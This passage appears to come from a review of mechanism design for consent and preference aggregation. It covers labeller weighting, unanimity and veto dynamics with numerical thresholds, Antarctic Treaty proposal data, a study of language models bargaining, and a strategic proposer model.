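A plain average has linear regret in this model because it always weights labellers equally, however reliable they are. The median, which was the solution for Kleine Buening and colleagues, also fails here because the labellers have a different aim. Their labellers care about what the final policy does, while Hao and Duan's want as much influence on the combined report as possible. Under a median rule, each of Hao and Duan's labellers tries to submit the report that the system will pick, so the reports converge on an arbitrary number.

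That second aim would also weaken Hao and Duan's guarantee. In one of their simulations, with five labellers, 100 rounds and 50 comparisons per round, the recommended α is about 0.12. A completely wrong report on one comparison then reduces a labeller's weight by only about 0.24%. Someone who cares about a single issue could build up influence with honest reports and lie about that issue while losing little of it. The method also requires a correct answer to check reports against, which may not exist when parties disagree about values.

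### Refusing because others might

A party may also refuse a good proposal because it expects others to refuse, as van Elteren and Kleshnina show in *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026). Suppose refusing brings a party a private benefit s, such as credit for standing firm, whether or not anyone else refuses. Agreement brings it a larger benefit b, but only if all N parties consent. If each of the others consents independently with probability q, consenting is worth b × q^(N−1) on average. It is therefore rational only if

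q ≥ (s/b)^(1/(N−1)).

When s/b = 0.5, the chance that all the others consent must be at least one half. The minimum probability of consent required from each of them therefore rises with the number of parties, from 0.50 with two to 0.84 with five and 0.93 with ten.

Universal consent and universal refusal can each persist once established, even though everyone prefers consent. This could be a problem for a learner that explores by making many weak proposals, because parties who come to expect refusals may start refusing good proposals too.

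Repeated decisions can help if the burden rotates. When each party has one unfavourable proposal per cycle and benefits from the others, consent can be rational even if s is larger than b. The condition is

s ≤ b × (1 + β + … + β^(N−1)),

where β is the weight a party gives to the next round. With s = 1.8b and β = 0.6, the sum is 1.6 for two parties, which is too low, and 1.96 for three, which is enough. Here, adding parties makes consent easier because each party has more favourable proposals to look forward to.

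Votes may also hide what parties think. In a variant where vetoing lowers a party's payoff and parties otherwise care only about the outcome, one opponent vetoes and the others avoid the loss by not vetoing. A designer who satisfies that opponent may then discover another. Consent can be just as misleading when a party may stand aside without supporting a proposal. Van Elteren and Kleshnina simulated pairs of learning agents that were very likely to interact again. About 95% of proposals passed, but in 84% of rounds a proposal passed with someone standing aside. Only three of 1,000 pairs had learned rules that neither agent could ever gain by abandoning.

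They also examined 366 proposals made under the Antarctic Treaty, where any consultative party present can block a decision. The parties adopted 80% of proposals to revise existing arrangements at the meeting where they were submitted, but 38% of proposals for new ones. The two groups differ in other ways, and adjusting for some of these differences reduces the gap from 42 to 28 percentage points. If the pattern holds elsewhere, a learner that needs everyone's consent will find it easier to try small changes than new options.

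Players can miss an agreement because nobody proposes it, not only because someone refuses it. *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026) studies language models that bargain under a unanimity rule. In the study's final 60 games, every offer that would have benefited all players passed, but in 28 games no such offer passed under either of the two conditions tested, because no player made one.

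The proposer may be strategic too. Li and Xu, in *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent*, model a proposer who tests a project, privately sees the result and may lie about it to the approvers, who must all consent. If several results could lead to a proposal, the proposer would always report the most persuasive one. The proposer therefore does best with a test that has only two results, "propose" and "don't propose", and is designed to leave no reason to misreport either. With several approvers, the test only has to convince the one least likely to accept. For a developer seeking sign-off on a system, this favours a public pass/fail test over a detailed report that the approvers can't verify.
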